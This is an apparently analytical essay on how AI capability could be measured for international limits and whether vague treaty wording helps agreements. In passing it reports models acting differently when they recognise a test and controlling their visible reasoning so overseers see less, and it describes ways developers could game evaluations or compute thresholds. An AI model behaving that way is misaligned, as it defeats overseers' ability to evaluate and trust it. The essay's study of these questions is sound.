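| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These scores suggest that stronger pretraining improves behaviour. They don't support the other half of the argument, that more reinforcement learning worsens it, because Anthropic didn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning. The evidence also comes from only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary.

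OpenAI has the opposite worry. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for overseers to read. Kaplan accepts this and concedes that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. But Kaplan expects better pretraining to also improve the AI systems that monitor other models. No published work has yet directly compared the two dangers, so Kaplan's warning is a good reason against limiting only loss, but a weak one for leaving pretraining unlimited.

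### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of the three measures to compare. An arithmetic operation is the same at every company, and inspectors can count operations from the training logs once the parties agree which runs to include. But compute measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do.

Developers can reach a given ability with less compute by improving their algorithms, for example with cleaner data, a network design that learns faster or better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calls this software efficiency. It estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable, so ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order. OpenAI gave a smaller model more training after pretraining, partly because doing the same with the larger one would have taken too long while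 competitors were catching up.

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient are rough. The MIRI draft of 2025 assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, assumes that it falls to a quarter. After three years, the same compute would go 27 times as far on the first assumption and 64 times on the second. If efficiency improved fourfold every year but the parties lowered a compute limit by only two-thirds, then after five years developers could train models with about four times as much effective compute as the parties intended.

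Both rates may now be too low. Kaplan says that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. That tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about 20 months if it improves fourfold.

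A developer could also spend 10²⁷ operations having a large model write practice problems and solutions, then train a smaller model on them with 5 × 10²⁵. The smaller model is below a 10²⁶ limit only if the rules don't count the operations used to make its training data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that companies increasingly improve results by letting a model reason for longer when it answers a question, and a limit on training doesn't cover that computation.

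Developers usually don't need tricks to stay below a compute limit, though, because every company already wants to save money by training the same model with less compute. Ordinary engineering therefore weakens a compute limit even if everyone obeys it. By contrast, making a model's loss look worse is useful only for evading a rule. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, who for this reason thinks loss is a much better measure than compute alone, but isn't sure it is the right one for a limit.

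### Tests made of realistic tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR has skilled people do each task and uses the time they need as its length. A time horizon of eight hours therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself takes. Because METR tests finished models, the time horizon reflects reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

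*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR runs the same tasks on models from different companies, so time horizons compare those models more fairly than the loss figures that companies publish for their own models.

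METR's results are very imprecise for the best models, the ones an agreement would most need to classify. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. METR's David Rein said of the measurement, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If an agreement had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below it. At a doubling every 3.6 months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

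The interval was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. To estimate a time horizon well, METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, which changed the estimates for many models. By February, METR described even the larger collection as nearly saturated. In March, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A treaty that set a limit in hours would therefore also have to specify which tasks and which version of the statistics to use.

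Testing will take more work as AI systems improve. If the current trend continues, the best time horizon will rise from 27 hours to a full month of work in about nine months. Having three skilled people attempt each of 30 month-long tasks would take 90 person-months. Evaluators may also run out of tasks that a computer can mark, because long projects usually involve decisions with no clear right answer.

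In one task in METR's November report, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model can do 27-hour programming tasks and still be poor at choosing what to research. A limit based on the programming score might stop it long before it could run a research project alone.

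Performance in everyday work may also be far below what these scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on extrapolation rather than direct tests by METR, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable, but a gap that large matters when translating a test score into a level of danger.

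Merging many tests gives steadier results, but still can't separate models that are close together. Three models from late 2024 and early 2025 have these scores and 90 per cent intervals on Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The index clearly separates o1 from o3, but Gemini's interval overlaps both of theirs. Anthropic's version of the index scores o3 at 149 instead of 147. If an agreement set the limit at 148 without naming a version, o3 would be above the limit on Anthropic's version and below it on the other.

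A company that wanted a low score could give its model poor tools or too little time. An outside evaluator could prevent this by choosing the setup. Anthropic's comparison shows how much the setup matters, because it tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and in Kaplan's audit the best-behaved model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested.

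### Ranking, comparing and locating danger

Someone who says that capability can be measured may mean only that evaluators can rank one company's models. Loss and task-based tests both do this fairly well, and a ranking would be enough for a rule on how fast the models improve. For example, a company could promise not to lower its loss on a fixed test by more than 0.03 a year. Even this rule would need protection against the tricks that Kaplan describes, but it wouldn't need a scale shared with anyone else. Mowshowitz similarly argues that how loss changes within one family of models matters most at first.

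A common limit also requires a fair comparison between companies. Most of the obstacles are practical rather than scientific. For example, companies may not want to hand over their raw models. Evaluators can use the same texts and tasks for everyone, correct for differences between tokenizers, and publish the version of each test. Drafters would still have to say what happens when the confidence interval for a model's score includes the limit. If they presume the model is over the limit, its developer has a reason to pay for a more precise test.

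Neither achievement shows where danger begins. OpenAI could match loss figures to abilities only after its models had shown those abilities. Pachocki says that whatever appears between losses of 0.68 and 0.7 may be something nobody tests for today. Loss may also have a lower limit, and nobody knows what it is. Near that limit, a tiny improvement in loss could come with a large jump in ability, so past jumps are a poor guide to the size of the next one.

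Some measures are closer to the danger than the usual performance scores are, and would be more relevant to a limit on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic has begun publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents' actions. Lorica argues that AI's share of research and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance scores. But nobody knows whether the danger begins when AI does 50 per cent of the research or 95 per cent.

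The parties could still set a cautious limit without knowing where danger begins. They could choose the capability level of a model that millions of people have used for a year without a catastrophe, and require permission to exceed it. This needs a fair comparison between models and some experience of their use, and both are available. The experience wouldn't prove the level safe forever, since people may find new uses for old models.

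## Whether vague terms help agreements to be made and kept

Negotiators often accept vague wording because they think it will bring in parties that would refuse anything firmer, and that those who sign will then do something useful. There are too few AI agreements to test either idea, so the evidence comes from treaties on other subjects and from laboratory games played for money.

### Measuring vagueness in treaties

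In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong study 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series. Two trained coders read each agreement and rated it on a four-point scale from very vague to very precise, mainly by asking how easily someone could tell whether a state was complying. An export quota for coffee is very precise, while the African Charter's promise of "the right to civil and political rights" is very vague because the charter doesn't define either kind of right. A third coder checked all the agreements for precision alone and changed 15 per cent of the ratings, almost always by one point.

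| Subject | Very or somewhat vague | Very precise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 2% | 36% |
| Security | 19% | 36% |
| Environment | 30% | 21% |
| Human rights | 39% | 15% |

Human coders can disagree, so other researchers count words instead. They started with seven words, including "appropriate", "reasonable" and "adequate", and added synonyms to make a dictionary of 54 words that negotiators use to leave room for interpretation. A treaty's score is the share of its sentences that contain at least one of these words. Across the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, the score averages 9.3 per cent and ranges from zero for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to 23.4 per cent for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose founding document the two sides in the Cold War negotiated almost word by word.

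Anyone can repeat the count, but it would work poorly on AI agreements. It would include "where appropriate" in the Paris Call but not "frontier models", which creates more uncertainty about who is covered. A treaty can also score zero because it contains very few commitments.

Neither method gives much support to the common assumption that large groups need vaguer texts. In the statistical models that allow for other differences between treaties, the number of parties makes no clear difference to precision. Treaties whose founders included exactly one major power do score as vaguer on the dictionary measure. This may be because a dominant state likes terms it can interpret for itself, but a treaty between the United States and China would include two major powers.

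### When a mismatch hurts

Koremenos (2016) argues in *(Im)precision and reservations* that human rights treaties are vague because they tend to involve a particular kind of disagreement, which also occurs in other fields. She rejects the suspicion that they are vague because governments don't mean them.

Vague terms can help states reach an agreement when they disagree about definitions but don't need to do exactly the same thing. Suppose two states agree to abolish child labour, and one counts anyone under 18 as a child while the other stops at 15. Each might wish the other used its own definition, but both still prefer this agreement to none. Superpowers negotiating arms control, however, have to settle on a number, even if they disagree about what it should be. If a treaty said only "reduce ballistic weapons" and one side cut far more than the other, the side that cut more could end up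 worse off than with no treaty.

In the random sample, the parties disagree over terms but don't need to match each other exactly in 51 per cent of human rights agreements and in no economic agreements. Koremenos and Hong find that disagreement over terms doesn't predict vagueness by itself. But agreements whose parties need to match exactly have about six times the odds of a higher precision rating, compared with agreements whose parties disagree and have no such need. Once the calculation includes this difference and the number of parties, human rights agreements are no longer significantly vaguer than security agreements.

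The explanation is persuasive, but the test has two weaknesses. The researchers had to infer from each agreement's goals and history whether its parties needed to match exactly. They used separate coders for this and for the wording, which helps, but a coder who reads a treaty full of quotas may still conclude that exact quantities mattered. The sample also contains only agreements that states concluded, so it can show where negotiators use vague words but not how many negotiations would have failed without them.

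In one case, a vague phrase saved an agreement. When members of the Organization of American States drafted their human rights convention, 12 of the 23 allowed abortion in some circumstances and couldn't accept the draft's protection of life from the moment of conception. The negotiators added the words "in general", which let each government tell its public that the convention agreed with national law.

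This reasoning applies differently to AI duties that often appear in the same document. If one company stops at 10²⁵ FLOP while its rival reads the same clause as allowing 10²⁷, the first company loses its competitive position and gets nothing in return. A limit on training therefore resembles a limit on missiles. Incident reporting is more like rules on child labour, since two companies with different ideas of a "serious" incident can still learn from each other's reports. The White House Accord and the Paris Call mostly concern monitoring and testing, so their vagueness may do less damage than it seems to. Vagueness suits the Seoul commitments less well, because each company chooses its own stopping point and a mismatch there can be very damaging.

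Human rights treaties also give some reason to hope that vague terms will become firmer. The Universal Declaration of 1948 didn't explicitly ban the death penalty. A 1966 covenant restricted it, a European protocol in 1983 banned it with an exception for war, and a global protocol in 1989 banned it unless a state had reserved the right to use it in wartime. In the sample, 13 human rights agreements had opt-outs, and states have withdrawn opt-outs from more than half of these agreements. But the shortest gap between the death penalty agreements was six years, and AI developers won't wait that long between models.

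### Whether vagueness brings in more members

A model by Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, shows why vague terms could either attract members or put them off. Countries negotiate over how precisely an environmental agreement will state its obligations. Each then chooses how much to cut pollution, partly to please its own voters and partly to avoid looking bad abroad. For a country with average institutions, the result is

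effort = (1 − *γ*) × (what it would do alone) + *γ* × (what full cooperation requires), where *γ* = *ar*/(1 + *ar*).

*a* is the precision of the agreement, from 0 to 1, and *r* is how much the government cares about its reputation abroad compared with its voters. Suppose a country would cut 1 unit on its own and full cooperation requires it to cut 10.

| Precision (*a*) | Concern for reputation (*r*) | Units cut |
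| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 8.2 |

An agreement's effect depends on its precision multiplied by how much the parties care about their reputations. A perfectly exact agreement among governments that barely care what others think achieves no more than a vague one among governments that care a lot. An exact limit on AI would likewise do little to restrain a company that could ignore criticism.

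A country deciding whether to join weighs the burden of its own extra cuts against the benefit of making everyone else cut more. Vague terms reduce both. In the model, precision raises membership if most countries have strong institutions, because those countries can comply easily and want to raise the standard for the rest. It lowers membership if most have weak institutions or if capacities are evenly spread.

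Kassab and Zaki examine five ozone and climate agreements from 1980 to 2018. They score each agreement from 0 to 2 on each of six features, such as numerical targets and penalties. The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols each get 10 points out of 12, while the Vienna Convention, the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement get 4 or 5. They report that vagueness makes countries less likely to ratify.

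That result is weak evidence, because the measure of vagueness partly depends on the decision it is supposed to explain. For each country, the researchers multiply an agreement's vagueness by 1 if the country ratified it and by 0 if it didn't, so a country's score changes when it ratifies something. When they try to explain whether a country had ratified any of the agreements, using this measure instead of the number of existing members raises the share of variation explained from 63 to 99 per cent, although real political decisions are rarely that predictable.

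They also find that a one-point rise in vagueness is associated with about 3 per cent more carbon dioxide emissions. This only weakly supports the idea that countries do less under vague terms, because it relies on the same measure and the link isn't statistically significant when they leave the quality of institutions out of the calculation.

Two larger studies that Kassab and Zaki summarise suggest the opposite about membership. Bernauer and colleagues found that, among 211 global environmental treaties, fewer countries ratified those with precise obligations. Spilker and Koubi found a similar pattern in the decisions of 160 countries on 220 agreements. Neither study shares the problem with the vagueness measure, so on balance vague obligations probably attract more members.

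Bernauer and colleagues also found that clear provisions on monitoring and enforcement didn't put countries off, but they suspect this was because countries expected the provisions to do nothing. Inspectors who could read an AI company's training logs would be much harder to ignore. The finding therefore may not show that negotiators of an AI agreement could leave a limit vague to win signatures while still being exact about inspections.

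### Hiding who pays

Vague terms may attract members by making it harder to see who loses. The Kyoto Protocol set clear emission targets for the United States and other industrialised countries but none for China. Opponents in Washington could point to the difference, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

Agranov and Schotter tested this idea in the laboratory in *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2012). Players earned money only if they coordinated, but the possible outcomes paid them unequally, so they preferred different ones. Before they chose, an announcer who knew the payoffs and wanted the group to do well sent them a message. Agranov and Schotter found that an ambiguous or vague message could help the players coordinate by hiding the inequality.

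In an invented example, two companies must adopt the same safety test. Test A is worth 9 to the first company and 3 to the second, test B is worth 3 and 9 respectively, and choosing different tests is worth nothing to either. If a trusted adviser recommends A and reveals these figures, the second company may hold out for B, and both may end up with nothing. If the adviser recommends A but says only that both will gain, the second company has less reason to resist.

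An adviser can use vague terms to hide an agreement's payoffs only if the companies can't calculate them. AI developers can largely do this for training compute, so no adviser could hide which of them a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop. Vagueness might hide more about newer measures. Before OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures, outsiders couldn't have said which company a limit on loss would affect first.

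### Firm and vague terms in the same text

Negotiators tend to use vague words for the promises that are hardest to keep, so if states break vague treaties more often than precise ones, the cause may be the difficulty of the promises rather than the wording. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found an agreement where chance had largely decided which promises got firm wording.

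In October 1991, about 50 people from 35 countries met in Paris to discuss national human rights institutions, independent public bodies that investigate abuses and advise on laws. Few expected to write an agreement. Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted one privately, and the meeting adopted it on the third day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993. The drafters mostly favoured features they knew from their own countries. One person close to the talks recalled that they had never heard of Spain's human rights ombudsman.

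Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards 107 countries gave their institutions. The Paris text firmly recommends eight of these, such as the power to investigate. It recommends nine in vague or optional language, such as the power to compel evidence, and omits five, such as protection from dismissal without cause. Before the meeting, existing institutions had 63 per cent of the safeguards that later got firm wording and 64 per cent of those that got vague or optional wording, so the firmly recommended safeguards had not been more common. Experts later rated the firmly recommended safeguards slightly more important and no easier to introduce.

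Among countries that set up institutions after the meeting, a safeguard left out of the text had a 55 per cent chance of adoption. Firm wording raised this to 74 per cent, while weak wording made no difference. In authoritarian states, the chance rose from 42 per cent for an omitted safeguard to 81 per cent for a firmly worded one. The text wasn't legally binding, so precise wording can matter even when no court will enforce it.

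The comparison with older institutions is more worrying.

| Chance that an institution has the safeguard | Set up before Paris | Set up after Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democracies, firm wording | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies, weak wording | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states, firm wording | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian states, weak wording | 64% | 44% |

These figures imply that a typical authoritarian state went from about 11.0 to 10.4 of the 17 safeguards the text mentions. It gained some of the firm ones but lost slightly more of the others. Linos and Pegram think such governments wanted credit for meeting the international standard without creating a body that could trouble them, so they did what critics could easily check and made less effort on the rest. This part of the evidence is less certain, because different countries acted before and after 1991 and the authoritarian group contains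 only 30 states.

AI developers are in a similar position when they want a reputation for safety but find safety work expensive. If an agreement requires them to report incidents within 15 days and to maintain "adequate" security, a company with a limited budget will make sure its reports arrive on time, and may take staff away from security to do it. Drafters who can make only some duties exact should therefore choose the ones that matter most. If they choose the ones that are easiest to specify, the agreement may produce less safety than one that is equally vague about everything.

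### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

Vague terms can also cause resentment between parties that both intend to keep their promises. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed that people treat a contract as a reference point. If the contract allows a range of outcomes, each side may feel entitled to a good one and do a worse job if it doesn't get it. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this with 328 students in Zurich.

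In each of 15 rounds, a buyer offered either a rigid contract with one fixed price or a flexible one that let the buyer choose the price later from a range. Sellers competed for the contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. Everyone then learned the seller's cost, which was 20 points with 80 per cent probability and 80 points otherwise. If the cost was 80, a rigid price was too low to cover it, so the trade fell through and each side got 10 points. Under a flexible contract, the buyer could raise the price so that the trade went ahead. Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality raised the seller's cost by 5 points and reduced the buyer's payoff by 40, so a seller would choose it only out of spite.

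The results of the main version of the experiment differed from those predicted by standard economic theory, which holds that sellers will never do this and that buyers will always choose flexibility.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
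| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with flexible contracts got higher prices than sellers with rigid ones but sabotaged the product about four times as often. Without sabotage, the two sides together would have earned an average of 108 points under a flexible contract and 100 under a rigid one. They actually earned about 96 under either. Sabotage by resentful sellers cancelled the gain from being able to adapt, though flexible contracts would have earned the two sides more than rigid ones if high costs had been more common.

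An AI company could do its share grudgingly, much as sellers in the experiment added 5 points to their own costs out of spite. If it expected "frontier models" to exclude its next system and an auditor decides otherwise, it might answer the auditor's questions as narrowly as the agreement allows. Negotiators could reduce such disappointments by agreeing on a narrow range for the threshold. When the experimenters lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, sellers sabotaged less. A limit between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP should similarly cause fewer disputes than a limit on "highly capable" models.

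The benefit of rigid terms depended on how the parties had arrived at them. In another version of the experiment, a random device set the price instead of an auction, and sellers sabotaged rigid contracts too. *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder) concludes that a contract works as a reference point when a competitive market has set its terms. *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, by the same authors, still found the effect in more realistic conditions, where the parties could make informal agreements and renegotiate. But no market will set the terms of an agreement between the United States and China. A government that felt bullied into accepting a limit of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP might resent it as much as a vague one.

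### Agreements among a few AI powers

Some of these findings conflict only because the researchers measured different things. Bernauer and colleagues counted ratifications, while Linos and Pegram looked at what governments did. Vague terms can attract more members while leading each one to do less. The findings on ratification still conflict, but the evidence that vagueness attracts members is better than the evidence that it deters them.

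Each member also matters more in an agreement among a few AI developers than in most of these treaties. A climate treaty with 180 members loses little if a small country stays out. If four companies lead the field and three stop training larger models, the fourth may get ahead.

Suppose an agreement works only if all four companies sign and keep it. Each company has an 80 per cent chance of signing an exact limit and, if it signs, a 90 per cent chance of keeping it. Each has a 95 per cent chance of signing a vague limit but, if it signs, only a 50 per cent chance of stopping where the others expected. If the companies decide independently, all four sign the exact limit 41 per cent of the time and the vague one 81 per cent of the time. But the exact agreement works 27 per cent of the time and the vague one only 5 per cent. The vague agreement would do better only if each company that signed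 had more than about a 76 per cent chance of keeping it.

The comparison changes for duties that are useful even if only some companies perform them. If each company that reports its accidents helps the others, the expected number of companies that sign and comply is 4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 2.9, with exact terms and 4 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 1.9, with vague ones. Vague terms would match exact ones if 76 per cent of signatories complied, and a single defector no longer ruins the result. Companies also have less reason to cheat on reporting than on a limit that could make them lose their lead, so it may be reasonable to accept a loose definition of an accident in order to include all four.

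The leading AI powers also have more capable institutions than most treaty members. They can count operations and audit laboratories, so in Kassab and Zaki's model an exact text should attract them. But the model assumes that capable countries want the others to do more and will accept a higher standard themselves to get it. A government that would rather win the AI race than slow everyone down has no such reason to sign.

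## How developers behave near a limit they cannot locate

A developer that has signed an agreement must still decide how close to the limit to go. Supporters of open triggers often say that developers will build right up to a known limit but be careful around an unknown one. Supporters of fixed numbers reply that a limit does not restrain developers if nobody can locate it. Both can be right, because a developer may keep further away from a slightly uncertain limit than from a known one, yet ignore a very uncertain one.

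### A developer that can reach 118

Suppose a developer gains 1 for each unit of capability its model has, and the most capable model it can build would reach 118 units. If the model passes the trigger in an agreement, the developer loses 30, perhaps through a fine or a ban on sales. Assume for simplicity that inspectors catch every breach and that the developer can't disguise what its model can do.

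If everyone knows the trigger is 100, the developer stops there and gets 100. Going on to 118 would leave it with 88 after the penalty.

If the wording is a little vague, the trigger could be anywhere from 90 to 110, with every point equally likely. Each unit beyond 90 then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing 30. That is an average loss of 1.5 for a gain of 1, so the developer stops at 90. If the trigger could be anywhere from 80 to 120, each unit beyond 80 adds only 2.5 percentage points, and the average loss is 0.75. The developer then goes all the way to 118, even though this gives it a 95% chance of incurring the penalty.

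| Where the trigger may be | Payoff from stopping where no penalty is possible | Average payoff from going to 118 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 88 | Stops at 100 |
| 90 to 110 | 90 | 88 | Stops at 90 |
| 80 to 120 | 80 | 89.5 | Goes to 118 |

As the range of possible limits around 100 widens, the developer moves down to stay at the bottom of it. When the range reaches 88 to 112, staying at the bottom earns the developer 88, the same as it would earn by ignoring the limit and paying the penalty. If the range widens any further, the developer jumps to 118.

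A lower precise limit could produce the same caution as vague wording. A known limit of 90 also stops this developer at 90, though parties who can't agree on 90 may still agree on a phrase that might mean 90. A known limit of 80 would fail because the developer would rather have 88. A known limit of 100 would not stop a developer that could reach 140, since it would have 110 left after the penalty. A bigger penalty helps in all these cases. If the penalty were more than 40, the developer in the table would stop at 80 even under the vaguest wording.

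### Uncertain legal standards

Courts create the same problem when they enforce phrases such as "reasonable care". The classic analysis is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), gives the full mathematics.

In their model, a company chooses how far to take some risky activity, *x*. It gains B(*x*) and causes harm L(*x*) to other people. A court later decides how much was allowed, and if the company went further, it pays for all the harm. F(*x*) is the chance that the court's standard turns out to be below *x*, so the company expects to end up with B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*). Let *x*\* be the level that is best for society, where a little more activity would bring as much extra harm as extra benefit. If the company goes slightly beyond *x*\*, its payoff changes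 at the rate

[1 − F(*x*\*)] L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*) L(*x*\*).

The term before the minus sign is the company's incentive to go too far, because it may escape liability and so expects to pay for only some of the extra harm. The term after it is the company's incentive to hold back, because each further step raises the chance that it will have to pay for all the harm.

Suppose the best level is 100, the harm at that level is 30, and one more unit adds 1 to the harm. The court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 100. The company has an even chance of escaping liability, so it expects to gain 0.5 by going one unit further, before counting the added risk of being held liable. If the range is 20 units wide, that unit raises the chance of paying 30 by 5 percentage points, which costs 1.5, so the company has reason to stop short of 100. If the range is 100 units wide,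 the added risk costs only 0.3, so the company has reason to go beyond 100. An uncertain standard can therefore push companies away from the best level even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

This caution depends on a large penalty for a slight breach. Under some legal rules, a company pays only for the harm it caused beyond what was allowed, so a slight breach costs it almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that under such rules, uncertainty about the standard always encourages companies to go too far. Fines in proportion to the excess would therefore remove any caution that an AI agreement's vague wording might have produced.

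In principle, regulators could correct either problem by changing the penalty or moving the standard. But they would need to know how uncertain developers are, and Calfee and Craswell concede that very little is known about how changing a standard's wording affects what courts do.

Later work on legal uncertainty is more favourable to clear rules. *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that less uncertainty tends to produce both more compliant behaviour and larger private gains. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that this is why big companies lobby for clarity and will accept less favourable rules to get it. The developer in the table would likewise slightly prefer a known limit of 90, because it gets 89.5 on average when the trigger is somewhere between 80 and 120. Everyone else would then face a model at 90 instead of 118.

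### Stopping just below a known limit

Economists call it bunching when people cluster on one side of a line where the rules change. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of money laundering, explains that researchers usually measure bunching by fitting a smooth curve to cases well away from the line. The curve estimates how many cases there would be near the line if nobody had reacted to it, and any excess over the curve is bunching.

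*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examined the estimated values of public purchases in Colombia around two legal thresholds. It found 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the small-purchase threshold, or 86 per cent of all those in the last 5 per cent below the line. Officials had put 12,561 of them at exactly the threshold value, which the law allows. Just below the higher threshold, for tenders, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63 per cent. People do stop just short of known limits, at least when they can choose the figure themselves.

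There is hardly any evidence on whether AI developers bunch below compute thresholds, and no published study seems to have tested it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways developers could build a frontier model while staying below a threshold, such as expanding an existing model or reusing parts of others, but a list of methods doesn't show that anyone has used them to avoid a rule. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below California's threshold, but many were so far below it that saving money is a more likely explanation than avoiding the rule.

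Bunching would also be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules rely on figures developers report themselves. There are also few models to study. By mid-2025 developers had trained at most about 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the Colombian study had about 167,000 purchases at the lower threshold alone. Developers have also had little reason to bunch, because neither the European nor the Californian threshold requires anyone to stop training. A threshold that did would give them a much stronger reason, so their behaviour so far is a poor guide to what they would do under one.

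### Groups that face an uncertain catastrophe

The developer in the example worries only about its own penalty. If dangerous AI would harm everyone, each developer's safety also depends on what the others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this kind of shared danger with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. When the group needed 150 chips, each player could buy 15 for €6, receive €7.50 from the group's purchases and avoid the loss. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

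When players knew they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the number needed but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss. Only one bought enough to have any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7 per cent. These groups bought 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when the number needed was certain.

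Members of the uncertain groups also proposed a higher target, averaging 166 chips compared with 152 in the groups that knew the number, but 82 per cent of them then bought fewer than they had pledged. Only 2 per cent did so in the groups that knew the number. An ambitious declaration about a poorly understood danger may therefore be weak evidence of what its signatories will do.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range.

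| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions rather than a replication. In the 145 to 155 condition, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.

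Theory had predicted a collapse between the second and third rows. Suppose the others have bought their share of the chips needed for complete safety. The last chip costs a player €1 and returns €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. If the range is *w* chips wide, that chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. It is worth buying only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips. By the same reasoning, the developer goes to 118 when each further step adds too little risk.

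These experiments are about uncertainty in nature. A random draw set the number of chips, much as physics determines the point at which an ice sheet collapses. People decide what a vague clause means, however, and a developer can lobby them or hope for leniency. They can also limit punishment to the developer that went too far, whereas the loss in the experiments hit the whole group. The effect of a wide range on the value of one more step back carries over to vague clauses, but the high rates of failure may not.

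The experiments apply more directly to the danger from AI itself, since nobody knows how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter people, countries need to create their own penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could set a heavy penalty for exceeding an exact numerical threshold. That threshold wouldn't have to mark the point where danger begins, because developers would be responding to the penalty. Uncertainty about where danger begins can therefore be a reason to make the wording more precise, although defenders of open triggers usually conclude the opposite.

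Narrowing the range later may restore some restraint. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a game in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. With a known threshold of $120, 90 per cent of groups raised enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent raised $120, its average value.

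Other groups started with the wide range and learned halfway through that it was narrower. Learning that it was $84 to $156 barely helped, and 40 per cent of groups reached $120. Learning that it was $108 to $132 raised the figure to 70 per cent, but with ten groups in each condition, the difference from 30 per cent could be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of these groups contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

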